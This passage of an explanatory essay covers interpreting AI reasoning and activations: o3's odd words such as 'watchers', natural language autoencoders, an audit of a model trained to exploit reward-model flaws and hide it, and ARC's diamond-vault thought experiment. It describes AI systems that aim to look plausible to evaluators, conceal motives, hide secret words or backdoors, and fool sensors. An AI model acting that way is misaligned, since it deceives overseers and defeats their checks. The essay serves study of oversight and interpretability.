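Not every odd word works, since asking for a "record" answer barely changed the number of sentences. But some of the effect may not come from what Gemma learned. The short-answer word started from the embedding of "accurate", which cut replies to 597 words on its own. It would also be useful to know how people respond, because someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and write less. If so, the synonym wouldn't be unique to models. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google and may have learned from similar material, so their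 agreement doesn't show that other companies' models use "lack" this way.

The published plug-in scores are all for concepts that people already had words for, so the researchers could tell when a description was wrong. They also trained a word for a concept much less familiar to people, answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. If Gemma described this word, there would be no human definition to check the description against, so the plug-in score would be most of the evidence about its accuracy.

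### "Watchers" and "Redwood" in o3's reasoning

Some models acquire unusual words without anyone intending it. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to write what it wrote in successful attempts. If the reward depends only on the answer, the training doesn't require words in the trace to keep their dictionary meanings.

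*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, tracks how o3's use of certain words changed during part of its training, before any safety training. The model was tested in five scenarios, including a programming task with no solution and a repeated game. Early on, it rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario's story, such as whatever was checking or scoring the model. In a game, "scoreboard" could mean the players' points or the score the model expects for its work as a whole, and the sentence may read naturally with either meaning.

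Finding these words took extensive manual review. Words like "disclaim" and "illusions" are much easier to find, because a program can compare how often each word occurs in the traces and in ordinary web text. That comparison doesn't reveal the problem with "unused", because the agent uses the word about as often as people do.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a trace in which o3 considers giving poor predictions but writes that it wants "to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, takes "watchers" to mean people who may be reading the reasoning. One commenter thinks the word sounds religious and compares it to how a person might think about supernatural beings who can read minds. Another thinks it just means that someone may be reading.

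The rest of the sentence counts against the supernatural reading, since gods and spirits don't usually run tests. It fits people or programs that check the predictions, and "they" in the next line, "they want 95%", could be the people who set the task. But someone can test predictions without seeing the reasoning behind them, so this excerpt gives little support for the more specific idea that the watchers read the trace. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's broader description, oversight from outside the scenario, fits better, partly because it is less specific.

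METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest instead that the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, much as English speakers call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. If they are right, METR may have mistaken a loose use of the name for a false belief. In the five o3 scenarios, "Redwood" occurred more often than "OpenAI", usually near talk of deception, evaluation or alignment. This supports the broader meaning but doesn't rule out that the model was sometimes wrong about who was testing it.

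Familiar words also cause confusion. In the traces, the model uses "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably, and likewise "reward", "grade" and "score". Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore found it hard to answer even basic questions, such as whether the model thinks it is in an evaluation, because it may use that word to mean training.

### "Disclaim" and the case for empty repetition

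In other traces, the context hardly helps. 1a3orn quotes a line from a paper on scheming that reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", followed by more than ten repetitions of a few of these words. In another excerpt, o3 first writes "we also disclaim", where the verb could mean roughly what it usually does, to deny or add a caveat. A few lines later it writes "they can compute disclaim—they escalate—they vantage", where no ordinary meaning of "disclaim" fits. After more repetitions, the model writes "Ok I'm going insane" and returns to readable English.

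1a3orn lists several possible causes. The words might belong to a more efficient private language that has drifted away from English. They might also be spandrels, biologists' term for features that evolved as by-products and had no function of their own. An athlete who happened to wear red socks during an important win may keep wearing them. Reinforcement learning is even less selective, because it makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including a word that the model happened to repeat after some good reasoning.

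The repetitions favour the second explanation, since someone using an efficient language would hardly need to repeat a word ten times in a row. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise associate "disclaim" and "illusions" with degenerate reasoning and treat "watchers" separately. But the fact that some odd words are empty doesn't mean they all are. A word can also have meaning in one sentence and later lose it in a repetitive loop, as may have happened with "disclaim".

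Words could also be useful without meaning anything. 1a3orn's third suggestion is that filler helps the model get out of a rut by pushing old ideas further back in the text, much as a walk might help a person. The excerpt that ends with the model stepping back fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the model got stuck and eventually recovered without the filler's help. One commenter describes chanting "math math math" to get into the mood for mathematics and suspects that models may do something similar. If so, "illusions" would not refer to anything, just as the second "math" in the chant doesn't.

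### What is reported of later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the programming model and found that 0.55% of the tokens in its reasoning were in a non-Latin script. The rate was 0.016% for GPT-5, about 34 times lower, and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The count leaves out foreign words in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish or German words, so it may understate how often the model switches language.

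According to Apollo, the foreign words that appear in otherwise English reasoning often make sense as substitutes for English ones. They are easier to interpret than "watchers", because a reader can see that they are unusual and look them up. But a translation that fits the sentence may still be wrong, because the model may have changed the meaning of a Chinese word, as o3 seems to have done with "scoreboard". Apollo also found foreign words more often where the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops, so here too some may be meaningful and others meaningless.

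Much less has been published about the vocabulary of still newer models. If their traces read like ordinary English, that may be partly because of how they were trained. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some of the training of recent OpenAI models used graders that could see the reasoning, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. A grader that rewards clear writing could lead a model to write more clearly without making it use each word in the sense readers expect.

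### What replacing the words could settle

Researchers could try a version of plug-in evaluation on o3's vocabulary. They would stop the model just after it writes "watchers", replace the word with "the people who check the predictions" or "anyone reading this reasoning", and let it continue a few hundred times from the original and from each replacement. If the first phrase led to much the same continuations as the original word and the second didn't, that would favour the first interpretation. So far, researchers seem to have relied on reading and counting to interpret these words. OpenAI would probably have to run the test itself, because outsiders can't edit o3's reasoning partway through.

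Deleting the words would test whether they do anything. 1a3orn predicts that performance will fall a lot if they belong to a private language, and little or not at all if they are spandrels. The commenter Jozdien expects a small drop, but points out that even this would be hard to interpret, because the edited text would no longer look like anything the model normally writes, and that alone could cause mistakes. Deleting the same number of ordinary filler words would provide a comparison. Suppose this changes the final answer in 11% of runs, and deleting "illusions" changes it in 12%. There would then be little reason to think that "illusions" was special.

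Even if deleting a word causes a real drop in performance, that wouldn't show that the word has a meaning, since a chant or a pause might help in the same way. A word with a definite meaning might also be deleted without any drop, because the text around it gives much the same information. In "plausible to watchers—they might run tests", for example, the second clause conveys most of what "watchers" does. Researchers could get around this by deleting the word and the clause separately and then together.

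The results would also apply only to the tested version of the model, because the use of the same word changed during training. A replacement that leaves behaviour unchanged may still differ from the original in a way nobody measured, as the random words did in the experiment on wrong answers.

A replacement that works for the model may not help the person reading it. Suppose the agent explains that by "unused" it means "quiet", and this description passes the test because "quiet" selects the same 212 accounts every time. The administrator may take "quiet" to mean accounts that send no messages, and she would still not know that the auditor is about to lose access.

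## Translating a model's internal states into text and back

The agent's explanation of what it meant by "unused" is just more text, and it may not reflect what happened inside the model. An overseer could try to read the activations instead, but these are long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's method for turning them into English. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model rebuilds the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores.

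Translators use a similar check. One person translates a contract into French, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates the French back into English. If the two English versions agree, the French has probably kept the content.

### From an activation to a text and back

The researchers leave the model they study unchanged. They record its activation at one token of a text, usually about two-thirds of the way through its layers, and process this activation with two more copies of the model.

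The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, and software inserts that activation into the prompt in place of a word's embedding. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages without seeing the text the original model was reading. The second copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one where the researchers recorded the activation. It reads the explanation, and a simple formula, also learned in training, converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation. Together, the two copies form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

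In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentions a rabbit, and Opus then ends the second line with "rabbit".

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what it guesses a language model would be thinking at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Because Claude guesses from the text alone, this training could teach the verbalizer to say what people would believe rather than what the activations encode.

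In the main stage, the verbalizer explains many more activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to close reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to match the original activations more closely. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the style of the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

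### Scoring the reconstruction

Let *h* be the original activation, *z* the explanation and AR(*z*) the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

To get the squared error for one activation, subtract each number in the rebuilt list from the matching number in the original, square the differences and add them up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare *L* with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. They call the result the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

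FVE = 1 − *L* ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the agent had just two equally common states.

| The agent is about to | Original | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an account | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 |
| Delete an account | (−1, 0) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 |

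*L* is the average of the two errors, 0.24. Predicting the average activation, (0, 0), would give an error of 1 each time, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 1 = 0.76.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports 0.712 for Anthropic's public NLAs on text not used in training, so outsiders can reproduce scores in this range.

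### A code that reads as English

Checking a translation by translating it back fails if both translators make the same mistake. The French word *actuellement* means "currently", but English speakers often think it means "actually". If both translators think so, the English comes back unchanged, and only a French reader would find the error.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could easily share such a mistake, since they start as copies of one model and train together. The formula for *L* doesn't require the text to mean anything to a person. The verbalizer might learn to write "a calm, orderly passage" whenever the agent is about to delete an account, and the reconstructor might learn to rebuild the "delete" activation from that phrase. The FVE would then be high, even though the administrator would learn nothing about the deletion from the text.

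To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then rebuilt the activations from the new versions. A code that depended on particular words or their order would break. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE fell substantially when they compressed an explanation to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but these changes also remove information.

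Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the rewording test on one public NLA, with the rewriting done by a model that had no part in the NLA's training. Rewording worsened reconstruction by only 2.1% as much as substituting the explanation of a different activation, which is good evidence against a code in the wording. In a related approach, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores explanations with an independent reconstructor, which couldn't have learned a private code together with the verbalizer.

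A code made of ideas could survive rewording, though. If the verbalizer wrote about ministers whenever the activation concerned kings, the French version would be about *ministres*, and the reconstructor could still infer kings. The models that do the rewording may also share associations that people don't have, as Gemma and Gemini seemed to with "lack". Having people read the explanations and restate them from memory would be a stricter test.

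In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ran a loosely similar test, giving a reconstructor short labels that another method had produced for parts of a model's activations. The scores were almost always very bad, but they suspect a flaw in their own set-up, so the result is not much evidence of a private code.

### High scores from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from summer 2026, tested how much the FVE depends on whether the explanations are true. The researchers trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5 7B. For the first, Claude wrote its best guesses for the warm start, as usual. For the second, they told Claude to make every statement false. For example, when given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then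 judged whether the verbalizers' claims fitted the text.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the first NLA less truthful while its FVE rose.

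One possible reason is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a small true part of each explanation. Even when Claude made up everything else, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on descriptions of that last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, which would be the kind of code that survives rewording. The 0.67 result favours the first possibility but doesn't rule out the second.

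The researchers also had Claude add a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information. So training removes useless falsehoods, but it can leave false statements that help identify the activation.

These were small NLAs, trained on a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE (0.61) but makes far more accurate claims, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

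### Picking out a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. It gives the example of an explanation that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the part about the decision, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction score.

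They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Part of the model's internal state seemed to represent Texas. When the researchers replaced that part with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the researchers had been wrong about the Texas part, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. A reconstruction score does not test a description like this.

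Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of a human reader to test the difference between identifying a conversation and describing it. He compared the explanation for each of 40 conversations with eight explanations taken from other conversations, and the right one did better in all 320 comparisons. He then changed one claim in an explanation so that it no longer fitted the conversation. The original did better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this result could well be due to chance.

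He had to assume that the original explanations were true, but many of their claims probably weren't. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false statements, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test is still close to the administrator's problem, because she needs to know which explanation is right when two differ in one claim, such as "accounts idle for 90 days" and "accounts nobody ever logged in to".

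### Which statements to believe

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. In the rabbit example, the verbalizer quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check these claims against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the results for Opus 4.6.

| Kind of claim | Example | Fits the text |
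|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | It mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean records, the verbalizer might name a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to be a good test of any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

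Suppose the administrator's company reads the agent's activations just as the agent writes "unused". If the explanations of several neighbouring tokens mention clearing out old accounts, she can be fairly confident about that theme. A detail such as "no login for 90 days" is the least reliable kind of claim. She can't check it against the prompt either, because it concerns the agent's rule and the prompt contains only her instruction. The rates in the table are for claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what a model intends.

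Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by having another AI reward true statements and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities. The NLA that had learned to avoid false claims called it an academic event with a "likely university setting". That is safer but less useful to someone who needs a detail. (Mossing works at Anthropic and helped to write the original paper, so this isn't an independent test.)

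### Comparing explanations with other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used five tests in which they knew some of the information an activation should contain. The explanations became more informative during training, but sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one test. The researchers concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

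An accidental discovery is more convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the model used it, and before anything obvious in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

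No such record exists for whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in the explanations for 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark and for less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. The comparison therefore shows that the explanations track something about tests, but not that the model believes it is in one.

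### Editing the explanation to change the output

Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Plug-in evaluation works similarly, but it puts the new description into the prompt, whereas here it enters the model as an activation. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from the original text and another from the edited text, and the difference between them gives a direction:

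Δ = AR(edited *z*) − AR(original *z*)

The researchers added a scaled version of Δ to the model's real activation and let the model continue writing. In the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", among other edits. With a large enough Δ, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

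Adding something mouse-like to an activation might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting Δ. Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than with a random change. Because the edit contained no instruction to give an odd number, this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using.

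But when the researchers replaced the real activation in the couplet with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may explain why it failed on Opus.

An early outside test shows why the comparison with a random change matters. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to three open models, which had to answer without writing out any steps. One problem asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, of which 561 is the smallest. When Hu and Greenblatt edited the explanation to be about powers of two,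 Gemma answered correctly.

Across 65 such problems, edits made for the problem itself corrected 11 answers, and edits borrowed from another problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to have worked equally well, so a corrected answer may not show that the diagnosis was right.

Their main result was also largely negative. They asked whether the explanations reveal the steps a model takes internally, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably". Some explanations included a suitable formula and the right intermediate values, but few showed reasoning that led clearly to the answer. The verbalizer may also have inferred the problem from the activation and generated plausible steps of its own.

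### Finding a hidden motive

For an overseer, the most practical test of an NLA is whether it helps someone discover what is wrong with a model. Anthropic ran this test on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide this. As a result, the Haiku model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind them.

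Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to write a recipe with chocolate, read the explanations of its activations and found references to "known reward model biases". The NLA's own training did not include the documents that taught the model about these biases, although the NLA started as a copy of that model.

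This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed more than 85% of the time. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read. The output of NLAs for a later layer included references to some of the habits but not to the reward model. With a new model, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) got another encouraging result with models that conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secretive version and had an NLA describe the difference. The description revealed the word for most of the models. An overseer could use this method only if she had an earlier version of the model to compare it with.

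### Knowledge that a model can't put into words

An NLA can reveal information that is missing from a model's answers to direct questions. Bazzani and Mossing had the small model Qwen3-8B guess the first language of people who had written English essays, the age of bloggers and the period of old books. It was usually more accurate when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the texts. Its activations apparently contained information that it couldn't use to answer a direct question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the texts alone, so a stronger model may have less of this unused information, at least on these subjects.

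The explanations were less helpful for identifying what caused an answer. In another test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to tell from the NLA explanation whether the hint had caused the error. Neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. On some other tests, including those on mathematical methods and the period of books, scores rose during the first 100 training steps and later fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

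The text may omit some information in the activations. A model can have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, and be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether an NLA would find the trigger. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The agent may still be about to delete something even if the explanations the administrator reads don't mention a deletion.

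## The vault problem and the limits of question and answer

An overseer would have less need to read a model's activations if developers could train the model to answer her questions with whatever it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is hard even when the question is simple and the model understands every word of it. "Latent" knowledge is information that a model uses in its calculations but leaves out of its output.

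### An AI that guards a diamond

The report describes a hypothetical vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it for her. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video the owner would rate highly, and carries them out.

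Many of these sequences are too complicated for her to follow. One might end with a perfect fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a diamond whatever happens. The video would look fine, so the AI would have no reason to prefer a plan that keeps the real diamond safe. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly unless its calculations reflected the swap, and in this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

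The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because she would have to keep improving her sensors to stay ahead of an AI that searches for plans that look good on them. They would rather ask the AI, so they add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, so during training a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

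### Two reporters with the same training score

Suppose the predictor and the owner both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which depend on which. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be the *direct translator*, which converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the owner's. For example, the predictor may have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are on the pedestal.

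The other reporter is the *human simulator*. It takes only the actions and the predicted video and works out what the owner would conclude from them.

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Right |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Right |
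| A thief tapes a photo over the lens and leaves its edge showing | Photo of a diamond | No | No | Right |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | Wrong |
| A hidden fault replays an old picture of the empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | Wrong |

The training data contain only cases like the first three, where both reporters give the same answers and get the same score, so training doesn't favour the direct translator. If a case like the fourth is accidentally included with the owner's mistaken label, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces her mistake.

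The administrator could have this problem even after she and the agent had agreed on what "unused" means. Suppose a developer trains the agent on accounts the administrator has checked, and she then asks it whether anybody still uses a particular account. If the agent is a human simulator, it would say what she would conclude from the records she can see. Follow-up questions wouldn't help, because it would answer them the same way, and copies of the agent would agree with one another under cross-examination. She would also do very well on a test of predicting its answers, since she would give the same answers herself.

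### A remedy and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which that method would produce a bad reporter.

One of the builder's proposals is to let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator supplies the labels, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find by thinking hard enough. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to hide a theft. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized. The direct translator gives the right answer because the predictor's calculations reflect the tampering.

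The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 flaws and so detects that the operator used flaw 9. This reporter can get every training case right that the direct translator gets right, because the operator is human and can use only tricks that a human could understand. If she hides something so well that even the predictor doesn't detect it, both reporters fail, so that case doesn't favour the direct translator.

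After training, the AI resumes control of the vault. It finds an attack that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people, through a physical effect in the transistors that nobody has discovered. None of the 100 checks covers this. The thorough human simulator reports that the diamond is there, while the direct translator would have reported that it was gone.

The builder could ask AI assistants to teach the operator the missing physics. But training a network to find useful patterns may take far less work than explaining them. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold could well take less computation to train than one that also explains why each protein folds as it does. Some of what the predictor has learned might then be impractical to explain.

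Another approach is to penalise the human simulator for the computation it does. To answer a question, it has to simulate all the reasoning the owner would do, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already calculated. This advantage may disappear if the predictor's variables are numerous and very different from the owner's, because translating them could then take more computation than imitating her. Christiano and colleagues still see some hope in penalising computing time, because they can't rule out that well-chosen training cases would keep the direct translator faster.

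### When the AI's model has no diamond in it

The builder next proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions and use it to label the training cases. But this model may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. They compare it to receiving the code of a simulation that we live in. We could run the code and watch ourselves walk around, but we would still have to find out which parts of it represent us.

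The predictor might track only atoms, in which case "the diamond" would be a pattern among an enormous number of variables. It might instead use higher-level concepts than ours and predict what a society will do without representing any individual person. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier mismatch, in which parts of the model have no short explanation. Some calculation on the predictor's variables would presumably still reveal where the diamond is, but the owner would have difficulty distinguishing it from others that give equally convincing answers.

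"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to questions with a clear answer, which excludes many philosophical puzzles. Suppose someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, and the AI represents only physical fields that change constantly. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes. If somebody swapped it for a duplicate, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The AI can get this right without a theory of what makes two chairs the same, as long as it distinguishes between the chair being left alone and being replaced.

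Other questions rest on mistaken concepts. If ten guests fell ill after a party, people who think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu might ask whether there was miasma at the party. An AI that knows about viruses could reasonably say yes if the guests caught a flu virus, because the virus is the real cause of the pattern these people attribute to miasma. It should say no if a poisoner was responsible. Christiano and colleagues think that the right answer in cases between these two is a matter for philosophers.

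### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised an older form of this worry in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying an untranslated language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part", a part of a rabbit still attached to the rest. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so pointing can't distinguish the two meanings.

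The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" favours "rabbit" over "rabbit part" only if he has correctly translated the phrase for "is the same as". That phrase might instead mean "belongs to the same animal as", in which case "yes" is the right answer for rabbit parts too. Whatever he asks, he can keep either translation of "gavagai" by changing how he translates other words.

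According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), a practical linguist chooses "rabbit" because a short expression probably refers to a lasting object that moves as a whole against its background. Quine accepts this as a working rule but denies that it has any objective basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* attributes to him the sceptical conclusion that nothing can ever settle which object a speaker refers to.

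The linguist and the vault's owner both have evidence that fits two interpretations equally well. But the linguist's two translations fit every possible case, whereas the two reporters disagree as soon as a thief leaves a perfect fake. Somebody with the right instruments could enter the vault and find out which reporter was correct. An overseer can safely ignore the difference between rabbits and rabbit parts, because the agent would still delete the same accounts if it thought in terms of "undetached account parts".

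Quine's linguist has only what speakers say and do, but the developer can also inspect the calculations that produced an answer. This helps only as far as she can interpret the calculations, and a follower of Quine could raise the same doubts about that interpretation. The text descriptions of activations in the last section show how hard it is to confirm that an interpretation is right.

### Natural latents

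The linguist's preference for whole rabbits would be better justified if every good model of the world had to contain something equivalent to them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind. A latent is a variable in a model that explains observations, as temperature explains the readings of several thermometers.

Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable. We call Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

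- **Mediation.** Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ: there are functions with Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either end of the container gives the same temperature. Once you know the temperature, learning exactly how the molecules move at one end gives you almost no information about how they move at the other.

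The theorem concerns two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each has a latent that meets the mediation condition, but Alice knows nothing else about Bob's. If hers also meets the redundancy condition, and only then, she can be certain that her latent is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

Redundancy is enough because it means both parts of the world contain the value of Alice's latent. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so it must contain that value too. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. This trivially meets the mediation condition, since once he knows *X*₁ he has nothing more to learn from it about *X*₂. Alice's latent can then be a function of his only if *X*₁ determines it. By the same argument, *X*₂ must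 determine it too.

### A coin of unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first 1,000 flips are *X*₁, and the next 1,000 are *X*₂.

| Possible concept | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias (its chance of heads) | Yes | Nearly: each batch gives it to within about 0.03 |
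| Whether heads or tails came up more often | No: 900 heads in one batch suggests more heads in the other than 600 would | Nearly: the batches usually agree |
| The full record of the first batch | Yes, trivially | No: the second batch doesn't reveal it |
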